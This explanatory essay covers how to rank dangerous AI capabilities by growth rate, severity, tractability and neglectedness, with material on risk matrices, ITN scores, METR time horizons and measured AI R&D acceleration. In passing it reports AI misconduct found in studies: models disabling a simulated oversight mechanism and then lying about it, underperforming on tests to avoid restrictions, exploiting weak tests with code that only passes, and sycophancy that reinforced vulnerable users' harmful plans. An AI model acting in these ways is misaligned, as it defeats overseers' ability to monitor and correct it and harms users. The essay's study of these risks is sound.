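# Ranking dangerous AI capabilities by growth rate, severity and tractability

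## Why dangerous AI capabilities have to be ranked

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could contribute to serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or the system's own conduct. Examples include writing working code for cyberattacks and persuading a stranger to hand over their savings. Developers, governments and funders don't have enough staff or money to watch every such capability, and the capabilities advance at different rates. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023), the company's written policy on catastrophic risk, sets separate warning thresholds for different kinds of danger, partly because improvements in different domains need not come at the same rate. Ranking means deciding which capabilities to test first and where to spend most on protection.

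Researchers group dangerous capabilities, together with the harms they lead to, into risk domains. Five of them come up again and again.

AI has already been used in real cyberattacks. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the case. For biological and chemical weapons, the fear is that a novice could follow a model's instructions and corrections to make a pathogen that spreads. OpenAI's framework put the possible toll of the worst agents in the millions.

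AI research automation, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, causes harm indirectly. For example, a developer might let one model grade the next model's safety tests, and the grader might miss a flaw that no engineer understands the process well enough to catch. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that came out of a May 2026 meeting of scientists, companies and government institutes.

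Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and that control is very hard to regain. An example would be a system that copied itself to rented servers and kept running after its operators had switched it off. The safety report describes a 2024 laboratory study in which models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when questioned, made false statements about what they had done.

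The last of the five, social influence, covers AI that changes what people believe, feel or do, from propaganda to flattery. Some users have taken their own lives after long exchanges with chatbots. In some incidents the chatbot had supported a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs and plans, though investigations continue. Other lists divide the field differently. The Singapore agenda has a separate area for child safety and image-based abuse, including "nudification", which means making fake nude pictures of real people.

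### Capability, propensity, use and harm

Arguments about which domain is worst often go wrong because one side is thinking of test scores and the other of casualties. Many other factors affect whether a high test score leads to casualties.

A capability is what a model can do when somebody sets it a task. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, measures specialist knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model from Meta, gives scores on this test of 22.0% for human experts and 40.7% for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. The test doesn't measure propensity, which is what the model tends to do when it has a choice. The model might refuse the question, or volunteer the answer to someone who never asked. Use is also distinct from capability, since a doctoral student with a failing cell culture and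 a would-be attacker can draw on the same skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore treats what a system can do and what a threat actor does with it as separate questions. Harm depends on much that no model controls, such as whether the attacker can get regulated materials and has the manual skill to work with them.

A model can have a dangerous capability without the propensity to use it, and the reverse is also possible. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated versions of dangerous tools, put them under pressure, and recorded which tools they picked. The models frequently picked the high-risk ones, although they lacked the skill to carry out such acts unaided. Similarly, attackers can use AI without it adding to the harm they cause. Attackers use AI in phishing, and identity-based attacks rose 32% in the first half of 2025,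 but incident reports rarely show how much of such a rise AI caused.

Risk usually means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that developers commonly measure capability instead, as a proxy. They have a decent reason, since they can test capability before release, whereas use and harm show up only afterwards. The proxy works tolerably for weapons, where lack of skill is part of what holds attackers back. But it is a poor proxy for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests, because a model doesn't have to be very capable to flatter someone. A ranking based on capability scores will therefore tend to place such harms too low.

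The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is meant to avoid this. It sets out how developers can manage risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. It lists 14 capabilities as possible sources of risk, along with 10 propensities and 13 other factors, such as the number of users and the tools a model can access.

Propensity is hard to measure, however, and the difficulty also affects measurements of capability. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. When the evaluation group Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded its results could not provide reliable evidence of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Any ranking is limited by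 the science of evaluating both properties, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the first edition of the Singapore agenda, called "nascent".

### Why progress is uneven

Much of the unevenness comes from how models are trained. Developers used to improve models mainly by making them larger. Increasingly, they improve them through further training after the first, general round. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the model is given a problem with a known answer or an automatic test and writes one or, usually, several attempts. A program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. This is repeated over a great many problems without a person reading any of the answers.

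*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[\mathrm{verify}(y,y^*)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $q$ is a problem from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y^*$ is its reference answer, and $y$ is an attempt by the model $\pi_\theta$. In the simplest case the function "verify" returns 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, so the first term falls as the model gets more answers right. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

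Verifiable domains are fields in which a program can check answers. In mathematics, software can check a proof line by line, and in programming, the computer can run the code against a set of tests. Where no such program exists, trainers can ask people to compare answers, which is slower and noisier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that human feedback remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning is strongest "when the reward can be checked".

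Success at cyber offence is relatively easy to verify. CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, measures whether a model can write an input that triggers a known flaw in real software, which a computer can check by running the program. Success at automating AI research is only partly easy to verify. A computer can confirm that training code runs, but researchers may need a long time to learn whether a new algorithm made a model better.

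Hands-on laboratory work can't be checked easily. AI-designed proteins often fail to function as intended, so somebody has to make and test the candidates to find the ones that work. Written questions about laboratory work do have an answer key, which is one reason to expect scores on virology tests to be ahead of practical laboratory skill. Social skill, like hands-on laboratory work, has no answer key. A researcher who wants to know whether a conversation changed someone's mind for good has to find the person again two months later and ask.

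However, a developer could also increase a model's social influence quickly, on purpose or by accident, without a verifier in the strict sense. It is hard to check whether the model told the truth or did the user good, but very easy to check whether the user was pleased. The safety report describes one experiment in which human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Other studies found that models became more persuasive when researchers trained them directly on whether the user was convinced.

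The barrier may also weaken in fields where programs can't reliably check answers. *RLPR* (2025) extends the method to these fields by replacing the checking program with the probability that the model assigns to a reference answer. Other methods draw the reward entirely from signals inside the model, though *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) still describes good rewards as hard to obtain outside fields with checkable answers. Experts disagree about how far the gains in mathematics and programming will carry over to other work.

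AI capabilities improve unevenly even within a domain where results can be checked. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a hacking competition for school pupils in 2025, then failed to solve any challenges in a professional one. Models also learn to exploit weak tests by writing code that passes but does not do what it is supposed to.

### Who has to choose

Developers have to choose which capabilities to evaluate and safeguard against. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI committed to testing specially adapted, worst-case versions of its models in every category it tracked, and to repeating the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. It would release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Each category on the list therefore requires repeated testing and could block a product's release. Leaving a category off avoids that work,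 and the developer may see no downside until the harm occurs. Twelve companies published or updated similar frameworks in 2025.

The Singapore agenda, which is meant partly to inform research funding, covers seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to mental health. It gives the research directions that experts judge most urgent within each area but does not rank the areas themselves, so a foundation that can afford to fund only two has to compare them itself.

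Governments assign specialist staff and write laws. They face what the safety report calls the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but the damage may come before there is conclusive data. The dilemma is worst in domains where performance rises quickly, because a law takes years and a new model takes months. Researchers can allocate only their own careers, which are slow to redirect. Someone who has spent five years learning virology cannot quickly switch to software exploits when growth trends change.

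### How attention moved, 2023 to 2026

Since OpenAI drew up its first list of domains, attention has moved from persuasion and misinformation towards cyber offence, autonomy and weapons, though not everywhere and not steadily.

- **December 2023:** OpenAI's framework tracks four categories, namely cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
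- **September 2024:** OpenAI releases a preview of o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, and performance on mathematics tests rises sharply.
- **Early 2025:** Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and in April OpenAI drops persuasion from the categories it tracks.
- **July 2025:** The EU code goes the other way and keeps harmful manipulation among the four risks that, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, signatories must always assess.
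- **February 2026:** The second *International AI Safety Report* narrows its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capability and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered.
- **July 2026:** The Singapore agenda names cyber attacks, sexual abuse material, biochemical misuse and AI that undermines oversight among its critical concerns, and gives sycophancy and mental health an area of their own.

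### Growth, severity and tractability

These decisions are based on three criteria. Growth rate is how fast measured performance in a domain rises. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Tractability is how much of the risk a given amount of extra effort would remove.

A foundation with money for only one programme in 2026 could reach a different choice under each criterion. If it goes by growth, it will probably choose cyber offence, where new models had abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%, according to Bengio and colleagues in the Singapore agenda. If it goes by severity, it has more reason to choose biological weapons, because a pandemic can kill far more people than a data breach. If it goes by tractability, it has more reason to choose image-based abuse. The same agenda describes the science in that area as comparatively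 mature and the main obstacle as standards and adoption, so a modest sum spent on getting existing filters and detection tools into use could prevent harm that is happening now. The foundation cannot choose among these programmes until it decides how much weight to give each criterion.

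## How likelihood, severity, tractability and neglectedness are combined

A foundation that has estimated how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and how much funding could help still has to combine those estimates into a single ranking. Most people who rank risks use one of two scores. Risk managers in companies and governments multiply likelihood by severity to get the expected harm. Philanthropic funders often multiply importance, tractability and neglectedness (how little money and work a problem receives now) to get an ITN score.

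### Expected harm

For a single harm, the formula is

$$H = p \times s$$

where $p$ is the probability that the harm happens within a stated period and $s$ is its severity. A 2% chance this year of an attack that would cost 50 billion dollars gives an expected harm of 1 billion dollars. If the attack could come in several sizes, the analyst multiplies each size by its own probability and adds up the results.

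This is the logic of ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's voluntary guidance on managing risk in any organisation. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the standard advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm.

Governments use a coarser version. Britain's register of national emergencies places 95 risks on a risk matrix with five bands of likelihood and five of impact. The lowest likelihood band is under 0.2% and the highest is over 25%, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Impact runs from "minor" to "catastrophic". A pandemic from an unknown pathogen is in the 5–25% band, with catastrophic impact. Officials score a "reasonable worst case" for every risk so that the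 government doesn't compare the best case for one with the worst case for another, according to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). AI as a whole is not on the matrix. The government treats it as a "chronic" risk, like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method, but officials do consider how AI affects risks that are on the matrix, such as cyberattacks.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

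According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources, Holden Karnofsky developed the ITN framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote the quantitative version in late 2014. It consists of three ratios:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

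The percentage of the problem solved is the denominator of the first ratio and the numerator of the second, so it cancels when the ratios are multiplied. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way between the second and third ratios.

This formula already includes expected harm, $H$. When the problem is a risk, the good done is the harm prevented, so solving 1% of the problem is worth 1% of $H$. If current spending is $R$ dollars and 1% more spending removes $t$% of the harm, the three ratios are $H/100$, $t$ and $100/R$, and their product is $tH/R$. Expected harm ranks problems by size alone, while the ITN score also accounts for how much a dollar can change, so it ranks uses of the next dollar. A huge problem can rank last if it's very hard to reduce or if others already spend heavily on it.

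The table shows this happening. Every number in it is invented, and all the amounts are in dollars.

| Domain | Likelihood per year | Severity | Expected harm per year | Harm removed by 1% more spending | Current yearly spending | Harm prevented per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1% | 2 trillion | 20 billion | 0.05% | 1 billion | 1 |
| Cyber offence | 50% | 20 billion | 10 billion | 0.1% | 500 million | 2 |
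| Image-based abuse | 100% | 1 billion | 1 billion | 0.2% | 20 million | 10 |

Biological weapons rank first by expected harm and image-based abuse ranks last, but ranking by harm prevented per extra dollar reverses the whole order. An extra million dollars raises spending to counter image-based abuse by 5%, which removes 1% of the harm, or 10 million dollars' worth. The same amount raises spending to counter biological weapons by only 0.1%, which removes 0.005% of a much larger harm, or 1 million dollars' worth.

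Each order suits a different decision. A government deciding which emergency would do the most damage needs expected harm, while a foundation with a spare million dollars needs the last column. But the last column applies only to the next dollar spent. If every doubling of spending removes the same amount of harm, the return on spending against image-based abuse falls to 2 dollars once that spending reaches 100 million dollars, and is no longer higher than the return for cyber offence. Dividing a whole budget therefore requires further rules.

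### Scores in place of quantities

Few people have real probabilities and dollar amounts, so most rankings use ratings from 1 to 5, which are often multiplied together. These ratings are ordinal, meaning a 4 is more than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much.

Multiplying band numbers can give two risks the same score even when their expected damage differs. With the British bands, an analyst who did this would give 8 both to a risk with likelihood 2 and impact 4 and to a risk with likelihood 4 and impact 2. The likelihood bands rise about fivefold at each step, so the second risk is about 25 times as likely. If each step of impact means ten times the damage, the first risk has about four times the expected damage of the second. If each step means three times the damage, it has little more than a third.

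AI safety researchers also multiply ratings. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts how far they agreed that solving a research problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars in economic impact. They multiplied the average answer by a similar rating for tractability, reasoning that a research area should do well on both. Multiplication rewards balance, since 4 × 4 is greater than 5 × 3. This is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but it doesn't estimate harm prevented per dollar, because "strongly agree" shows how sure an expert is, and an expert can be just as sure about a harm that kills 200 people as about one that kills a million.

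Bands also hide differences. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) calls this "range compression" and finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) checked this on Canadian data about infections that can be spread by blood transfusion. The infections classed as "low" risk differed a thousandfold in frequency times severity. People also narrow the scale by avoiding its ends. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) reports a finding by the analyst Douglas Hubbard that 75% of answers on a five-point scale are 3 or 4.

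Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can do worse than random guessing. This happens when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare. For example, suppose a matrix scores frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale at 0.5. It rates a hazard "low" if both values fall in the lower half and "medium" if only one does. If frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, a hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is rated medium, though its expected harm is only 0.035. A hazard with 0.375 for both is rated low, though its expected harm is 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller expected harm than every low one, so the matrix gets all of those comparisons wrong, while tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

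AI risks plausibly have this shape. Sycophancy happens in ordinary conversations every day and usually does little damage each time, while an engineered pandemic would be very rare and do enormous damage.

Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that risk matrices have many limitations but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data. In a separate reply to Cox, Talbot objects that the paper's example scales were poorly defined. Better definitions would make different users' ratings more consistent, but they wouldn't remove range compression, which comes from sorting values into bands.

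Vatanpour and colleagues provide better evidence in defence of risk matrices. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated in their data (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, yet the matrix ranked the real infections correctly. They found a reversed ranking only after adding artificial cases generated from a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. That seems right for an initial separation of obviously large risks from obviously small ones, but it is little help to a funder choosing between two domains in neighbouring cells.

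*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) found in online experiments with 2,699 people in total that readers understood a matrix better when its labels rose geometrically (1, 5, 25 and so on) in step with the quantities behind them. Adding scores is legitimate if the scale is logarithmic. If every two points mean a tenfold increase, for example, adding two scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent.

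### Extreme and overlapping harms

Some problems remain even when real numbers replace ratings. Severity in some domains is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. For example, if a domain has a 10% chance of a $1 billion loss, a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion loss, the expected harm is $11.1 billion, and $10 billion of that comes from the rarest event.

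When British officials choose a reasonable worst case, they leave out "highly unlikely extremes". The government says this keeps preparations proportionate, which is probably true for planning hospital beds. But in the imaginary domain, leaving out the rarest event would cut the expected harm by about 90%. Past losses are a poor check because a 20-year record would probably not include the event that matters most. The ranking by extra dollar is just as sensitive to extreme events. If the average severity of a biological attack in the invented table were 20 times higher, biological weapons would move from last place to first.

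Analysts can also count the same harm twice. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" as separate risks, but they acknowledge that an AI system that helped make a bioweapon could belong to both. Adding the two ratings would count that attack twice. The problem is milder when one event causes another. According to the British guide, a national power outage could knock out water, communications and transport, and the register lists a loss of water supply as a separate risk. AI research automation is similar because faster research could bring forward dangerous capabilities in every other domain.

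The remedy is to list the events that could do damage and assign the damage from each to only one domain. An analyst can then estimate what AI research automation contributes by calculating how much the total would fall without it. This is laborious, and analysts can reasonably disagree about where to assign a particular event. The overlap may not matter much for a plain ranking if it inflates every domain about equally, but there is no particular reason to expect that it does.

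### When neglect is a poor guide

Neglectedness is in the ITN formula because returns usually diminish. The first people to work on a problem take the easy opportunities, and those who come later get less for their money. Analysts usually assume that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to what others already spend.

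*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, also published as *Most problems don’t differ dramatically in tractability (under certain assumptions)*, uses this assumption to argue that tractability should vary less between problems than importance does. A problem ten times less tractable than a normal one would take ten doublings of resources, or about a thousand times as much, to make the progress that one doubling usually brings, and few problems are that intractable. In support of the assumption, the essay cites mathematics, where the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially while the percentage of conjectures proved each year has stayed roughly constant.

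But returns don't always diminish. Suppose a country wants every company that makes DNA to order to check its orders for dangerous sequences. If only half of the companies do so, an attacker can use one of the others. Early funding therefore adds little protection, while the funding that brings in the last few companies adds a great deal, so a funder who avoided the project because it already had money would be making a mistake. Something similar may be true of AI safety research. Experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated eight research areas as highly important but not tractable with 10 million dollars over two years, and O'Brien's team thinks these areas probably need larger, longer programmes.

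Neglectedness is also easy to mismeasure. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay on the framework's "back-of-the-envelope calculations", warns against defining a problem broadly to estimate its importance and narrowly to count its funding. For instance, someone could count all the damage from cyberattacks as the problem, but only grants labelled "AI and cybersecurity" as the spending. That would leave out most of what banks and software companies already spend on defence.

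The essay also shows how a broad definition can inflate a score. In its example, an analyst takes a programme to vaccinate 100 people and redefines the goal to include 100,000 more people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold. If the analyst assumes that tractability can't have fallen by more than a factor of 100, the programme looks at least ten times better, even though the money would still go to the same 100 people. This error is much more likely with "loss of control" than with "fake nude images", because the boundaries of "loss of control" are much vaguer.

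The essay therefore presents ITN estimates as reliable mainly for narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. AI risk domains are mostly broad, speculative and unlike one another. The essay suggests estimating the costs and effects of a particular project directly instead. O'Brien and colleagues went partway by asking experts what a fixed 10 million dollars would achieve. To answer, an expert has to consider whether returns diminish, so neglectedness doesn't need a separate score. Supporters of ITN can fairly reply that a direct estimate depends on the same guesses, and that the three ratios at least show where each guess was used.

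### Where growth has to enter

Neither score includes a growth rate, so a domain where capability doubles every few months gets the same score as one that isn't changing if the two look alike today. Officials make a small allowance for change in the British register by assessing malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The shorter period keeps estimates from becoming outdated, but it doesn't show whether a risk is rising or falling.

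Growth rate fits most naturally into the estimate of likelihood. Suppose the chance of a certain attack is 1% this year. If it stays at 1%, the expected number of attacks over five years is 0.05. If it doubles every year, the yearly chances are 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, and the expected number is 0.31, about six times as high. However, test scores are only a proxy for risk, so a doubling in measured performance may not double the chance of an attack. The chance might barely change, or it might jump if the model passes the point where a novice no longer needs expert help. An analyst therefore has to justify the assumed link between test scores and likelihood in each domain.

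Growth also matters because safeguards take time to build. If a safeguard needs $L$ years before it works and then removes a fraction $r$ of the harm, the harm it prevents up to year $T$ is

$$r\int_{L}^{T} p(t)\,s\,dt$$

where $p(t)$ is the yearly rate of attacks at time $t$. Damage done before year $L$ is out of reach, however much money the safeguard receives. Cotton-Barratt makes a related point about research: if nobody funds a piece of work now, it will generally still happen, only later. Much of what a funder buys is therefore an earlier date. In the example where the chance doubles, a safeguard that arrives at the start of the fifth year instead of the end covers a year with a 16% chance of attack. In the example where it stays flat, the same head start covers a year with a 1% chance.

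Lead time can also determine when work must begin. Suppose measured capability is one-eighth of the level that would require a safeguard, and the safeguard takes two years to build. Capability must double three times to reach that level. If it doubles every year, that takes three years, and the developer has a year to spare. If it doubles every six months, that takes 18 months, and the safeguard will be six months late even if work starts today.

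Multiplying a finished score by a growth rate would be a mistake. If the likelihood estimate covers the next several years, it already includes growth, and multiplying again would count that growth twice. Fast growth can also lower a domain's ITN score, because a problem that is visibly getting worse tends to attract other funders, which reduces what an additional dollar achieves.

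## How fast each dangerous capability is growing

Of the five risk domains, only cyber offence and the autonomy that would make loss of control possible have published doubling times. The evidence on AI research automation consists of indices and success rates, mostly from the developers themselves. The evidence on biology consists of test scores and one randomized laboratory trial. Persuasion experiments measure how far people's opinions move, which doesn't translate into a doubling time.

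### Autonomy

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's autonomy by its time horizon. This is the length of the tasks the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a task, and times them. AI models then attempt the same task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The curve that METR (2026) fits to the results can be written as

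$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ hours. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The number $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, or a quarter of the 50% horizon if $\beta$ is 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026 but an 80% horizon of only about one hour. Anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it should look at the 80% figure.

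METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of the results, compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do everything an experienced employee does in that time, or that it can run unattended for two hours. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but it succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of about that length and failed every time on another third.

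Since May 2026, the record has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The task suite behind the record had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had to estimate how long many of the longer ones would take a person. When a model passes most of the long tasks, few data points remain to show where its success rate drops to 50%. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

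Small choices in the analysis can have large effects. METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because a few failures on easy tasks no longer flattened the curve. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the estimate to just over 7 hours.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements that add much longer tasks, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites the news site The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The essay *METR Time Horizons* had calculated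 the same pace, tenfold growth a year, from METR's January figures. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but the November figures show no sign of one.

The sharpest criticism of these numbers is that they don't describe ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by timing people who are new to the project, and Naam accepts that an insider might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a three- or fourfold gap, which is plausible because real assignments are much messier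 than test tasks.

### Cyber offence

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, applies the same idea to hacking. It first estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. It later cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have exceeded even that trend. For anyone planning defences, the revision raises the expected two-year increase in task length from eightfold to about 34-fold.

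OpenAI's own ratings also show how far this domain has advanced. The company rates GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol "Critical" for cybersecurity in the safety document published with the models, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so the rating can't record any further growth.

Trends in test tasks are a limited guide to real attacks. Test designers need a target with a known route to success so that a program can confirm the break-in. In a real attack, the company's staff may notice the intruder and shut off access halfway through.

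### From a doubling time to a deadline

A doubling time becomes useful for planning when somebody combines it with a capability threshold, the level at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. If capability is $X_0$ now and doubles every $D$ months, it reaches $X_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$ after $t$ months. Setting this equal to the threshold $X^*$ and solving for $t$ gives the time remaining:

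$$T = D \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{X^*}{X_0}\right)$$

Suppose the horizon is 2 hours and the threshold is 40 hours, a working week. The horizon has to grow twentyfold, which takes about 4.3 doublings. If it doubles every 4 months, the developer has about 17 months, and if it doubles every 8 months, about 35.

Errors in the current level affect the formula's result less than errors in the doubling time. If the true horizon is twice the estimate, the wait shortens by one doubling time, but if the doubling time is half the estimate, the whole wait halves. The wide confidence intervals on recent models still matter. Starting from Opus 4.6's central estimate of 12 hours and doubling every 4 months, a model would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, in about 15 months. It would take 5 months starting from the top of the confidence interval and 20 months from the bottom.

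The choice of measure can matter just as much. Going from Naam's 16 minutes at OpenAI to 40 hours takes more than seven doublings, or 29 months at 4 months each. That figure applies to a model that succeeds 80% of the time. Models would reach 40 hours much earlier if the threshold were a 50% success rate.

The formula also assumes that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time fitted to models that were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range would put later deadlines too early. The 2-to-40-hour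 example lies above that range, so this objection doesn't apply to it, though there are few tasks near 40 hours.

A developer can't determine from any of this where to set the threshold $X^*$. Nobody has shown that danger begins at 40 hours rather than 10 or 400, and changing the threshold by a factor of ten shifts the deadline by more than three doubling times.

### AI research automation

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's warning line for AI research automation is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In August 2026 the company reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration and that its models had not reached the line.

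METR staff then spent eleven weeks inside the company. In their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

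The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI maintains the original. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's own documents had given lower figures, at least 1.5 for one recent model and about 1.7 for another, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

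METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and was 1.4 when every developer's models were included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration was a company catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but compute is only one of those inputs.

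Even if the pace doubled, AI might not be the only cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the different causes add up, AI's share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. That is close to Anthropic's line but short of it, and both numbers are uncertain enough that AI could easily be on either side. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the line.

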